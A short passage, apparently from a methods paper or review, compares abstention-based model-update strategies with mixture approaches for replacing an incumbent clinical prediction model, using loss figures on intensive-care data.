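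These results do not show which approach is better for an operator with a sound incumbent. Both of Feng's strategies fell back on abstention, which carried a loss of 0.10 per case on the intensive-care data. The original model's risk started at 0.08 and rose slowly, exceeding 0.10 in some periods. In the other periods, a mixture would have lost less by falling back on that model than Feng's strategies lost by abstaining. A direct comparison could test both methods on the same stream of candidates, as Ma and Wu did with their gates. It would have to measure total errors instead of missed opportunities, because a mixture can use a good candidate without formally adopting it.
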